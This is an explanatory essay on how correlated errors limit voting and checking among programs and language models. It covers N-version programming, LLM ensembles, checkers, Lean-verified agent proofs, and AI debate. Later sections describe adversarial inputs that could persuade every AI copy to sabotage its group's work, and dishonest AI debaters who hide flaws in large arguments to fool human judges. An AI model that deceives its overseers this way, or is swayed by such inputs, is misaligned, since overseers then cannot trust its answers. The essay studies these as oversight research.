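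Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted version.

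The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 failed on fewer than one input in a thousand. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This actually happened 1,255 times, and eight programs failed at once on two inputs.

About half of the faults were in more than one program. For example, the angle formed by three points on a straight line can be 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student allowed for only one of these cases. One program failed 231 times because of this and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. But a shared fault doesn't always make programs fail on the same inputs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which goes wrong in borderline cases because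 of rounding. Each of their programs failed between 71 and 206 times for this reason, but two or more failed on the same input only eight times.

The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, and the student with the most experience of such systems made several of them. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. They concluded that voting helps less than it would if faults were independent, not that it is useless, and noted that they had tested only one small application. Some proponents of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

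*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. It used the original specification with 23 models and three programming languages, which produced 69 programs. Of these, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Most of the faulty programs had the same geometrical mistake. They calculated the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

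Voting still helped. Single programs failed 387 times on average, and majority votes among three programs failed 131 times. But one program failed 10,469 times, and without it the single-program average would have been 173. About 68% of the trios never failed. The others failed 416 times on average and never more than 419 times, so nearly all must have failed about equally often, probably on the same inputs. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program made but not the shared ones.

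### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

When a question has many possible answers, a vote can pick the right one even if many voters are wrong, as long as their wrong answers are scattered. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public collections of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models in one collection, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models in the other, the figures were 42% and 13%.

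Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or shared the same basic design. Agreement also rose with accuracy, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for those similarities. One possible reason is that better models no longer make careless mistakes, so their remaining mistakes are mostly on questions with a tempting wrong answer. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but still gain little from voting.

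In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula for effective votes to a panel of nine models from seven families. On the main task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the average correlation was 0.39 and the nine votes amounted to 2.18 effective votes. The table compares the panel with its best member and with a simulated panel whose members have the same error rates but err independently.

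| Task | Best single model | Panel of nine | Independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence follow? (first collection) | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| Does the sentence follow? (second collection) | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| Which explanation fits better? | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| Which of two replies is better? | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

More elaborate vote weighting closed at most 11% of the gap to the independent panel, except for one unstable method that did better on one task but worse than a simple majority on another. Unanimity was also much weaker evidence of a correct answer than it would be if the models erred independently. When all nine models agreed on the first task, they were wrong 9% of the time, rather than about 0.02%.

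The right answer on the first three tasks was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and on some items those people were divided. Even on items where at least 80% agreed, the nine votes were worth only 2.67 independent votes. Kohli estimates that ten human votes on these tasks are worth between 4.0 and 5.8.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with more voters, in a benchmark of 15 models on 305 four-option questions. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

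Manrique and colleagues attribute this to shared errors, but 11 of the 15 models scored below 84.3% on their own, so the weaker models also outvoted the stronger ones. The vote beat the average model, which scored 74.6%. Using the best model instead requires a set of questions with known answers to identify it. Correlation still has a large effect, since a vote among 15 independent models with the same average would score about 98%.

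At least one model was right on 98.4% of the legal questions, but voting cannot identify which model is right. Chen studies the share of questions that every model gets wrong, which is the lowest error rate possible for any method that picks one of the models' answers. On 330 mathematics problems, all 67 of his models got the same 17 wrong, or 5.2%. His estimates of this share from the correlations between pairs of models were only 2.1% to 2.6%, so even a careful measurement of correlation can underestimate it by half.

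Of 79 multiple-choice science questions, there were none that every model failed, but when Chen removed the options and had the models write their own answers, every model failed the same 10. The multiple-choice results make the models look more complementary than they are, because with dozens of models and four options, at least one usually guesses right.

Some of these shared failures probably come from the test rather than the models. If the answer key is wrong or a grading program rejects a correct answer, every model appears to fail. Among the ten hardest questions, Manrique and colleagues found one that was faulty and others that asked about a document the models hadn't received or a court ruling issued after their training.

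### What makes copies differ

Using different models makes voting somewhat more effective. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), 12 models wrote programs for 224 problems. A vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that independent errors would have brought. When all the programs came from one model, the vote achieved less than 30% of that gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt.

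For a vote among different models to help, the models need to be about equally accurate. In Chen's harder test, a vote among three models was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best of the three. When he matched the models for accuracy, a vote among three different models beat a vote among three answers from the best model by 2.7 points on average. Answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.80, which makes three votes worth 1.2 independent ones. The correlation between different models was 0.42, which makes three votes worth 1.6.

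Using models from different companies does not guarantee that they make different mistakes. Each of the three most correlated pairs on Kohli's panel combined models from different companies. A panel of only the best model from each of the seven families was equivalent to 1.93 independent votes, fewer than the full panel of nine, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard items.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why a lower correlation can make little difference. If two models accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, they both accept a false claim with probability

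p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two models each accept 25% of false claims. Lowering ρ, the correlation between their errors, from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 13.0% to 11.1%. Lowering each model's error rate to 20% and leaving ρ at 0.36 reduces that share from 13.0% to 9.8%. In the experiments, which read the models' judgements from their internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered ρ by the same amount as in this example. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the activity and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

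Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove that models share errors without knowing any right answers. They ask two models separately about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. The test misses cases where both models reject the true claim and accept the false one, so it gives only a minimum for the number of shared errors.

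A more promising approach is to choose models that write differently. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' replies together, since replies that share patterns compress better as a pair. After correcting for length and the mix of characters, they picked groups of five models whose replies shared few patterns. On separate benchmarks, these groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than groups of similar accuracy. Differences in the meaning of the replies didn't predict fewer shared errors once the differences in pattern were taken into account.

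Some of the avoided errors became abstentions, because a group gave no answer unless at least three models agreed. The gain is also modest for a tree. If it lowered the floor from 2% to 1.8%, the best possible root accuracy for the car tree would rise from 77% to 79%. Turkmen and colleagues chose models by how much new information each one added to the answers already collected, which consistently did better than choosing the most accurate models. Unlike Tieman and Markou's method, theirs needs questions with known answers to estimate that information.

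Varying the prompt has done almost nothing to make the votes more independent. When Kohli reworded the question, reversed the order of the options or made the sampling more random, the nine votes were equivalent to between 2.15 and 2.18 independent ones. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered this to 1.94. But all these variants asked the same question about the same two sentences.

Giving the copies different *information* should help more, though these studies didn't measure the gain because they gave all their models the same information. If none of the models has seen a court ruling, voting can't supply its contents, but a single model with access to the text could. In the car tree, a second helper could ask the landlord, or find out how the neighbour got permission for a charger. This helper may also be wrong, but probably not because of the clause about satellite dishes. Checkers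 should also benefit from different information, because a checker with the same blind spots as the answerer will approve the mistakes that voting fails to remove.

### Inputs that defeat every copy

Christiano's proposal to have copies deliberate and vote assumes that each copy goes wrong only by chance. He recognised that some inputs, which he called attacks, would make every copy go wrong. For example, a clever argument for sabotaging the group's work would convince every copy that read it.

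In the floor model, q is then the share of inputs on which an agent reliably fails. Even a tiny share can matter, because an opponent will search for these inputs instead of picking inputs at random. Christiano therefore thinks of security as how hard it is to find a bad input. *Security amplification* is his name for combining agents into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them.

His idea is to split an input into pieces so simple that none of them can contain an attack. To make "simple" precise, he imagines a person thinking up questions at random and defines the complexity of a question as

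−log(the probability that this person comes up with it).

Half the time, the person thinks of a larger question first and then picks one of its subquestions. Since "When did it happen?" could come from many larger questions, it is more probable, and therefore simpler, than most of them. If every question has N subquestions, a subquestion is sure to be simpler than the larger question it came from when that larger question has less than 1/(2N) of the total probability of all the larger questions the subquestion could have come from. With 16 subquestions the limit is 1/32, so this guarantee requires the subquestion to leave out about five bits of information about which larger question it came from.

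If the simplest attack on one copy is more complex than the pieces at the bottom of the tree, all of those pieces are safe. Christiano suggested testing this by brute force. Ten people each trying a question every 30 seconds could test about two million in a working year. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions would contain no attack, but not that 10³⁰ would contain none.

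The method loses some abilities when it splits up a task. For example, a translation will be worse if nobody may read a whole French sentence. Safe pieces also don't guarantee a safe group. A group that works out what a user wants and then searches for the plan that scores best could do harm even if every step looked harmless. Christiano later wrote that the splitting procedure he had in mind couldn't work on its own, although he still found the basic approach plausible.

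Splitting can help with ordinary shared mistakes too, because it changes the question the copies see. Helpers who misread the lease as a whole might do better if one of them listed the equipment it names and another checked whether a car charger is on the list. But each new node has its own floor, so replacing a node that has a 2% floor with three nodes that must all be right reduces errors only if their floors are below about 0.7% each.

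## Checking subanswers and going back to repair them

A *checker* looks at one answer at a time and either accepts it or sends it back, whereas voting compares several answers to the same question. The checker may be a person, a model or a program, and it can err by accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one.

### What gets past a fallible checker

Suppose a node is wrong with probability e, and the checker catches a share c of the wrong answers but also rejects a share f of the right ones. The node tries again until the checker accepts. On each attempt, the checker accepts a wrong answer with probability e(1 − c) and a right one with probability (1 − e)(1 − f). The error rate among accepted answers is therefore

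e(1 − c) / (e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f)).

If a node is wrong 5% of the time, and the checker catches 80% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones, the chance that an accepted answer is wrong is 0.01 / 0.9125, or about 1.1%. The chance of a flawless car tree rises from 51% to 87%. The table shows results for other checkers on the same tree.

| Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Error rate left | Root accuracy | Attempts per node |
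|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | – | 5% | 51% | 1 |
| 50% | 5% | 2.7% | 70% | 1.08 |
| 80% | 5% | 1.1% | 87% | 1.10 |
| 80% | 30% | 1.5% | 82% | 1.48 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.28% | 96% | 1.10 |

A vote among three independent copies at every node would give 91%, but it needs three answers per node. The checker in the third row needs about 1.1 answers and 1.1 checks per node, so it takes less work than voting if a check takes less work than an answer.

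Passing a check multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by (1 − c)/(1 − f), here about 0.21, where c is the share of wrong answers the checker rejects and f is the share of right answers it rejects. The check helps whenever c is greater than f. A second checker of the same quality would bring the error rate among accepted answers down to about 0.23%, but only if it misses different mistakes.

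As with voting, accuracy depends on how early the check comes. If the same checker is applied only to the final answer, and the whole tree is rerun whenever that answer is rejected, root accuracy with 13 nodes is 83%, compared with 87% when every node is checked. With 121 nodes, the figures are 1% and 26%. Almost every run of the larger tree contains a mistake, so nearly all the answers the checker accepts are wrong.

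### When trying again doesn't help

The formula assumes that every new attempt has the same 5% chance of being wrong. Retrying, like voting, doesn't help if the helper is always wrong about the same 5% of questions. The checker rejects wrong answers four times out of five, but the helper replaces each one with another wrong answer. After five attempts on average, the checker accepts one, so the final error rate is still 5%.

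The checker can also repeat its mistakes. If it always rejects the right answer to certain questions, retrying those questions can end only when it accepts a wrong answer. If 5% of questions are like this and everything else is as before, the error rate after retrying is 6%, which is higher than with no checker.

A limit on retries reduces both problems. If the node stops asking after three rejections, a helper who is always wrong about a question reaches that limit 51% of the time. A helper who is always right reaches it once in 8,000 questions, provided the false rejections are random. Three rejections in a row are therefore strong evidence that something is wrong with the question, the helper or the checker, so somebody should go back up the tree instead of asking again.

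### Going back up the tree

Computer scientists have studied this kind of backtracking in search problems. *Computing with Noisy Information* (Feige, Raghavan and colleagues, 1994) considers searching a sorted list for an item when any comparison may give the wrong result. An ordinary binary search compares the item with the middle entry, keeps the half that should contain the item, and repeats. If one comparison is wrong, the search keeps the wrong half and never returns to the other.

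The search first tests whether the item lies between the two ends of the current stretch. If the result is negative, the search returns to the longer stretch it came from. Once it has narrowed the list to a single place, it keeps testing that place. Each confirmation adds a credit and each contrary result removes one, and the search moves away only after the credits run out. A wrong turn usually adds two steps, one in the wrong direction and one back. If each step is right with probability p, the search gains 2p − 1 levels per step on average, so it eventually reaches the right place if p is above one half.

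The saving can be large. Suppose a search through a list of about a million names needs 20 correct steps, and a single test, wrong 10% of the time, determines whether to go back or which half to take.

| Method | Tests needed for at least 99% reliability |
|---|---|
| Majority vote at every step | 220 (11 per step) |
| Vote at every step until one answer leads by four | about 100 |
| One test per step, with backtracking | 36 |

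The 1994 method needs up to three comparisons per step, which would use up the saving on a list this short. Its advantage grows with depth because, with d levels, the number of tests grows in proportion to d with backtracking, but like d × log d, as it did for MAKER, if every test is repeated.

Backtracking works here because each test against the ends of the stretch gives new evidence about whether the search entered the wrong half earlier. A decomposition tree often lacks such evidence. For example, if a helper has misread the lease, the questions about price or range won't reveal the error.

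The search also needs errors to be independent. If a test gives the same wrong result every time, the search goes back up the tree and takes the same wrong branch again.

### Planted mistakes and real ones

How well a model checks work depends on whose mistakes it has to find. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried to teach three small models to correct themselves. They trained the models on worked solutions to four-digit multiplication problems and small Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the solutions, the researchers replaced one to four steps with mistakes, following each with a note that it was wrong and then the correct step.

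The training improved multiplication little or not at all. In Sudoku, two of the three models gained roughly ten percentage points and the third gained nothing. The models had learned to spot planted mistakes, but when they had to continue from a natural mistake, one that the same model had made without the special training, they often missed it. In Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of planted mistakes but only 8% of natural ones. In multiplication, it recognised 78% of natural mistakes but corrected only 40%, and it sometimes announced a mistake and then repeated it.

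The planted mistakes were realistic in content, since 10,000 of them included exact copies of at least 95% of the models' natural mistakes in multiplication. But they occurred in different places. Natural mistakes occur where the model is prone to them, and a model prone to writing a particular wrong sum will probably also accept it when checking.

This makes planted mistakes a poor way to test a checker. If a checker caught 94% of planted mistakes and never rejected a right answer, we would expect a root accuracy of 96% for the car tree. But if the checker caught only 8% of natural mistakes, the root accuracy would actually be 54%.

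### Correcting the source of an error

Finding a mistake isn't enough if it has already caused others. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, traced errors in the written reasoning of models that solve a problem and then try other solutions. They linked each error to the earlier one most likely to have caused it, forming trees that each start with a source error. When they corrected only a later error, the source kept producing new ones. Correcting the source slowed the growth in errors considerably, even after it had caused others.

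The same can happen with the lease. Suppose someone corrects the answer about home charging but leaves the false report in the shared notes. The helper who estimates the fuel saving may still assume that the family will use expensive public chargers. The repair has to start at the leaf, and everyone who used the leaf's answer has to redo their part.

Continuing to look for other solutions after the first often made the answer worse. Excluding cases where both the first solution and the later ones were right, Jiang and colleagues found that later solutions turned a right answer into a wrong one 13% to 21% of the time and a wrong answer into a right one 1% to 7% of the time. If the later solutions had been fresh attempts of the same quality, both kinds of change would have been equally common. Models make more mistakes after seeing earlier ones, which may be part of the reason.

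The models also got worse at accepting correction. When the researchers told Qwen3-8B about an early error during its first solution, it fixed the error 67% of the time. In nearly all the other cases, it changed the wording but continued with the faulty reasoning. During later solutions, it made only these superficial changes 64% of the time and refused to make a correction 31% of the time, so it fixed the error only about 5% of the time. This suggests giving repairs to a fresh copy of the model that hasn't seen the failed attempts.

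These results are limited because other language models identified the errors and judged which had caused which, and because the models in both experiments were much weaker than the best current ones. The best current models rejected all 30 impossible problems in Yang and Wang's test, but the contradictions in those problems were planted too, so the test doesn't show how often strong models notice their own mistakes.

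### Central checking in teams of agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared teams of AI agents with and without a central checker. The current version covers 260 combinations of model, task type and team structure, and each team has the same total token budget as a single agent. In an independent team, the agents work separately and the system joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, one agent hands out the work and checks the results before combining them. In a decentralised team, the agents debate with each other, and a hybrid team combines this debate with a central agent.

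| Team structure | Tasks completed | Failure rate relative to a single agent | "Trace-level error amplification" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1 | 1 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The trace-level factor in the last column estimates the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' logs. It can't mean that independent teams make 17 times as many errors and that a central checker cuts this to four, since a single agent already fails 53% of the time. Oddly, the factor is highest for the agents that never communicate, although the paper counts no coordination failures for them. It also didn't predict team performance once Kim and colleagues controlled for other measures of coordination.

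The failure rates are a better guide to what happens at the root. Kim and colleagues put the ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. The third column, calculated from their average success rates, gives slightly lower figures. Either way, the effect on final answers is small compared with 17.2.

Central checking still seems to have caught some errors. Centralised teams left out needed context at a rate of 8.3% and contradicted themselves at a rate of 9.1%, compared with 24.1% and 16.8% for independent teams. But the central agent also divided up the work, so checking can't explain the whole difference. On average, it only made up for what a team loses by splitting a fixed budget.

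Results varied widely around this average. Centralised teams raised the success rate from 35% to 63% on financial research, where agents can study different sources separately. They lowered it from 57% to 28% on planning how to craft objects in Minecraft, where each move depends on the one before. Independent teams did worse on the Minecraft task, at 17%.

### Checkers that may stay silent but are never wrong

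*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* develops a theory for checkers that sometimes give no verdict but never give a wrong one. It borrows from the error-correcting codes that repair lost data. A task consists of many subclaims. Some agents judge single subclaims or abstain, and others test whether several subclaims are correct together. An agent that has abstained can often use the test results to fill in its missing verdict.

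Suppose the third step of a four-step proof is flawed, and the agents confirm the first two steps but abstain on the last two. If a test of the first three steps together fails, the flaw must be in the third. If a test that includes the fourth step passes, the fourth is correct. A passed test shows that every step it covers is correct, while a failed test shows that a particular step is flawed only if the other steps it covers are known to be correct.

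Whether such gaps fill up across a large network can depend on a sharp threshold. In the simplest case, each subclaim is in three tests, and each test reports whether an odd or even number of its six subclaims are correct. A test can then settle a subclaim once the other five are known. Let ε be the share of subclaims on which the agents abstained, and x the chance that a subclaim is still open when a test needs it. From one round to the next, x becomes

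ε × (1 − (1 − x)⁵)².

With 40% abstentions, x falls to zero and the network settles nearly all the subclaims. With 45%, about 32% of them stay open however long the agents continue. The threshold is about 43%, so a small improvement in the agents can make a very large difference near that point but hardly any elsewhere.

Small groups of subclaims can also stay unresolved in a network that is otherwise above the required standard. If two steps are unresolved and every failed test covers both, exchanging more messages won't show which one is flawed, but an extra test that covers only one of them would. The theory can therefore help a designer decide where to add checks, but it leaves out confident mistakes and shared failures, which are the main problem when the checker is another language model.

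### Proofs that a computer checks

If a checker catches every wrong answer, the error rate after retrying is zero, however unreliable the helpers are. A helper that is wrong 99% of the time needs a hundred attempts on average, but its mistakes never move up the tree. Mathematics has a checker very close to this ideal. In the programming language Lean, people or AI agents write a proof in enough detail for a small program, the kernel, to check every step.

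Checking subanswers makes very large trees possible. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. The proof contains 29,511 theorems, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. If each theorem had an independent 0.1% chance of an undetected flaw, the chance of a flawless proof would be about one in seven trillion.

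The agents used Prove2Me, a platform that keeps each theorem's statement separate from its proof. To split a hard theorem, an agent states several smaller theorems and proves that the hard one follows from them, even if nobody has proved the smaller ones yet (Chen, Lu and colleagues, *Prove2Me*, 2026). The kernel checks this argument, which rules out a split whose parts don't together imply the hard theorem. The split may still fail because one of the parts is false or too hard to prove.

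Some of the parts were false, and the agents reviewed each other's statements to find these before anyone wasted time trying to prove them. The reviews could miss errors, as when one agent approved a false statement on the last day after arguing that a certain case was fine. Another agent calculated that case and found a counterexample. The kernel would have rejected any attempted proof anyway, so correctness did not depend on the reviews, which only saved work. An agent had found another false statement two days earlier, and the team corrected it and proved the whole branch in less than three hours.

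Checking every node separately could still miss circular reasoning, because Prove2Me tests each proof on the assumption that the theorems below it hold. Two theorems that relied on each other could both pass. The team therefore rebuilt the entire proof as one project, which would have failed if anything had been left unproved. A second kernel, written independently in another language, also accepted the proof.

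A sound checker doesn't organise the work either. Anthropic reports that its first attempts failed because the agents lost track of what they had done and stopped working together effectively. Prove2Me's shared graph of open and finished statements solved this. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a later experiment in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or human direction, using an ordinary database to share tasks and notes. But they started with 59 milestones on the way to the theorem and 47 lemmas that the earlier team had proved, so much of the work of dividing up the proof was already done.

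Proofs have also been checked this way for an older tree built without a kernel, the classification of finite simple groups. The classification lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, and its proof rested on about 15,000 pages by roughly 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by Axiom's staff, translated the proof into Lean in 24 days. They found many small errors and 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record. The most substantial concerned a key step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) reports that the theorem is true but its proof was wrong. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, proves the theorem by another route.

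The product formula implies that a proof of that length was almost certain to contain errors. It did contain errors, but they could be repaired without changing the final theorem. Mathematicians often have several reasons to believe a statement before they prove it, so a flawed proof is more likely to end in a true theorem than if its errors were random.

### What the kernel can't check

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement as written, but the statement may not mean what its author intended. It may omit a condition or rest on contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved. Chen and colleagues cite an audit that judged only about 43% of a set of proved statements to be faithful to their intended meaning.

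In a tree of proofs, most such slips are harmless. If a smaller theorem differs slightly from what the agent intended, but is true and still enough to prove the theorem above it, the proof remains valid. Chen and colleagues therefore have people check only the final statement, the definitions it depends on and a few milestones. To make checking easier, an agent that sees only the Lean code translates it back into ordinary mathematics, and a person compares the result with the original.

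Some theorem statements are harder to check than others. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line and involves only whole numbers and powers. A program confirmed that the agents' version matches the one in Lean's standard mathematical library. The classification of finite simple groups is harder to check because its statement relies on definitions of whole families of groups and of 26 exceptional ones. A mistake in a definition could change the theorem's meaning without invalidating any step of the proof.

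Most decomposition trees contain questions that no kernel can settle. A program could check the family's arithmetic and rules for combining answers, and even prove that "buy" follows from the nine leaf answers, but it couldn't determine whether the clause about satellite dishes covers car chargers, or whether the family should also have asked about boot space.

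## Flaws that nobody can locate in a large argument

A person can recheck all 13 nodes behind the electric car advice in an afternoon, but nobody can recheck a million. *Debate*, a 2018 proposal for supervising AI systems, is meant to make checking every node unnecessary. One AI system defends an answer by splitting it into subclaims, and a rival system disputes one of them. They then argue about that subclaim in the same way, and continue until they reach a claim small enough for a person to judge. In a tree with ten subclaims per split and six levels of splits, the person judges one leaf out of a million.

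This works only if the rival can tell which branch contains the mistake. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that the rival often can't. They had people debate physics questions in front of judges who knew less physics. A dishonest debater could often defend a wrong answer with a large argument that contained a fatal error somewhere. Both debaters knew the answer was wrong, but neither could find the error. They call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. The original theory of debate avoided it by assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power and can therefore find any error.

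### A number with a hidden factor

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes, and nobody is known to have factored it. A fast test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal the factors. Suppose a debater claims that it is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor between 2 and its square root, so the debater divides that interval into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each one, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. If the factor is equally likely to be in any range, each claim is 99.9% likely to be true, and an honest opponent can't identify the false one without factoring the number.

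This is a variant of Barnes and Christiano's illustration. The honest debater also has an argument, a proof that the fast test is reliable. The dishonest debater can answer it in the same way, by saying that some step must be wrong but it's hard to tell which.

The case against debate then rests on four premises:

1. The dishonest argument is large, and a few wrong steps are enough to make it invalid.
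2. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the wrong steps are. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.
3. An honest argument for a true conclusion can be just as large and depend just as much on every step, so a dishonest opponent can say the same about it.
4. The honest debater can't convince the judge that the opponent would have found a mistake if there were one.

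If all four hold, the judge sees nearly the same thing in both cases, because any step they examine is correct in the honest argument and almost certainly correct in the dishonest one. A judge who rejects all such arguments will not accept false conclusions this way, but will also miss the true ones.

The fourth premise fails for RSA-2048. The honest debater can explain that factoring is far harder than checking a short proof, so failing to find a factor is much weaker evidence than failing to find a mistake in the proof. Barnes and Christiano accept this and don't expect this example to cause trouble. They found no such giveaway in the physics arguments. An expert may sense that an argument approaches a problem oddly, but that sense is hard to pass on to a judge if it comes from having solved many similar problems. The judge also can't dismiss an argument for being unlike the reasoning that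 led the debater to the answer, because honest debaters have to spell out steps they would normally skip.

Two of the honest physics arguments each had about 30 nodes with less than half of the tree written out. At the leaves, the debaters disagreed by at most about four percentage points, with one near 100% and the other at 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a leaf, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably too much to ask. Their evidence is a set of worked examples, and they did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws.

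They expect the same difficulty to arise in iterated amplification, even without an opponent. A question may be split into subquestions that the model can't answer, and the resulting tree may look like a sound one until somebody expands all of it.

### What spot checks can find

With no clue where the flaw is, the judge can only check nodes at random. If one node in 1,000 is wrong, checking 50 gives a 5% chance of finding it. The odds are much better if a false conclusion requires many wrong nodes.

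| Wrong nodes among 1,000 | Chance that 50 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 950 |
| 10 | 40% | 258 |
| 50 | 93% | 57 |
| 100 | 99.6% | 29 |

These figures are for a checker that makes no mistakes. If the checker wrongly rejects 1% of correct nodes, checking 50 nodes in a flawless tree produces at least one false alarm 39% of the time. If the tree has a single flaw, the checker is then far more likely to raise a false alarm than to find the flaw.

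Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust a large argument only if random checks would reveal that it was wrong. The argument must be either small enough for someone to find a single flaw or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws. A proof that needs all of its 1,000 steps is fragile because one flawed step breaks it. A conclusion that rests on 1,000 separate observations and would survive the loss of 100 is robust, and 29 random checks are enough to test it. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are small or robust enough to check this way.

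### Estimating instead of pointing

One attempted repair lets the honest debater expose a bluff. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) considers a debater who claims to know which ranges contain a number's factors. The honest opponent multiplies two primes of their own choosing and asks a fresh copy of the debater which ranges contain the factors of the product. The post points out that this requires a supply of similar problems whose answers the opponent already knows, and for some problems, making one with a known answer is as hard as solving one.

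*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) instead changes what the opponent has to do. A prover, Alice, states an answer and splits it into subclaims. An estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each subclaim is true. Alice then picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim until they reach a leaf, which a person judges. Alice gains the difference between Bob's probability and the verdict if she named the right direction, and loses it if she was wrong. On the way down, the rules penalise Bob in the same way if his estimates for the subclaims don't fit his estimate for the claim above.

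Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime and divides the possible factors into ten ranges. Bob knows that one range contains a factor but not which, so he gives each a 90% chance of being free of factors. If Alice picks a range and says that 90% is too low, she gains 10 points nine times out of ten and loses 90 points the tenth time:

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0.

Saying "too high" also earns Alice nothing on average. A flaw that neither side can find helps the dishonest debater in ordinary debate, but not here, because Alice must know more than Bob to profit. She also receives a small reward at the start for agreeing with Bob's first estimate, and this reward favours true answers.

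### Stability

The same rules can hurt an honest Alice. Suppose her conclusion is true and depends on 100 subclaims, all true. Bob says that exactly one of them is false but that he doesn't know which. He therefore gives each subclaim a 99% chance of being true and the conclusion a 0% chance. Whichever subclaim Alice picks, Bob's probability is only one percentage point off. If he does this for three levels, his error at the leaf is one in a million, so he can deny a true conclusion with almost no penalty.

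Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims must not overturn the conclusion. If no subclaim's probability changes by more than ε, the conclusion's may change by at most

ρ × ε.

This is a worst-case version of the sensitivity of combining rules. The value of ρ is 100 for the 100 subclaims that must all be true, and about 4 for a majority vote in which two thirds of the subclaims are true.

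The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round to make up for the shrinking errors. With ρ at 4, if Bob's estimate for the main claim is 16 points off and he stays consistent, some subclaim must be at least 4 points off, and one of that subclaim's parts must be at least 1 point off. Because the stakes quadruple each round, Bob gains nothing by spreading the error out.

The protocol comes with two guarantees. *Completeness* means that an honest Alice who can answer every subquestion, and whose splits are all stable, earns on average at least

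1 / ρ^(d+1)

in a debate with d levels, whatever Bob does. *Soundness* means that for any strategy Alice chooses, there is a Bob with comparable computing power who limits her average reward to

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η.

The margin η can be made as small as we like by giving Bob more computing power. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly. Soundness doesn't require stability, so although a true conclusion can lose when its argument is unstable, instability can't make lying the better strategy on average.

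However, the reward for honesty can be very small. With three levels, it is 1/256 if ρ is 4 but 1/100,000,000 if ρ is 100, and η has to be smaller still. The computation Bob needs also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per split, because he must track every combination of answers. And the proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The procedure that constructs him uses the true answers, which nobody has, so it is an open question whether training would find him.

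### The correction

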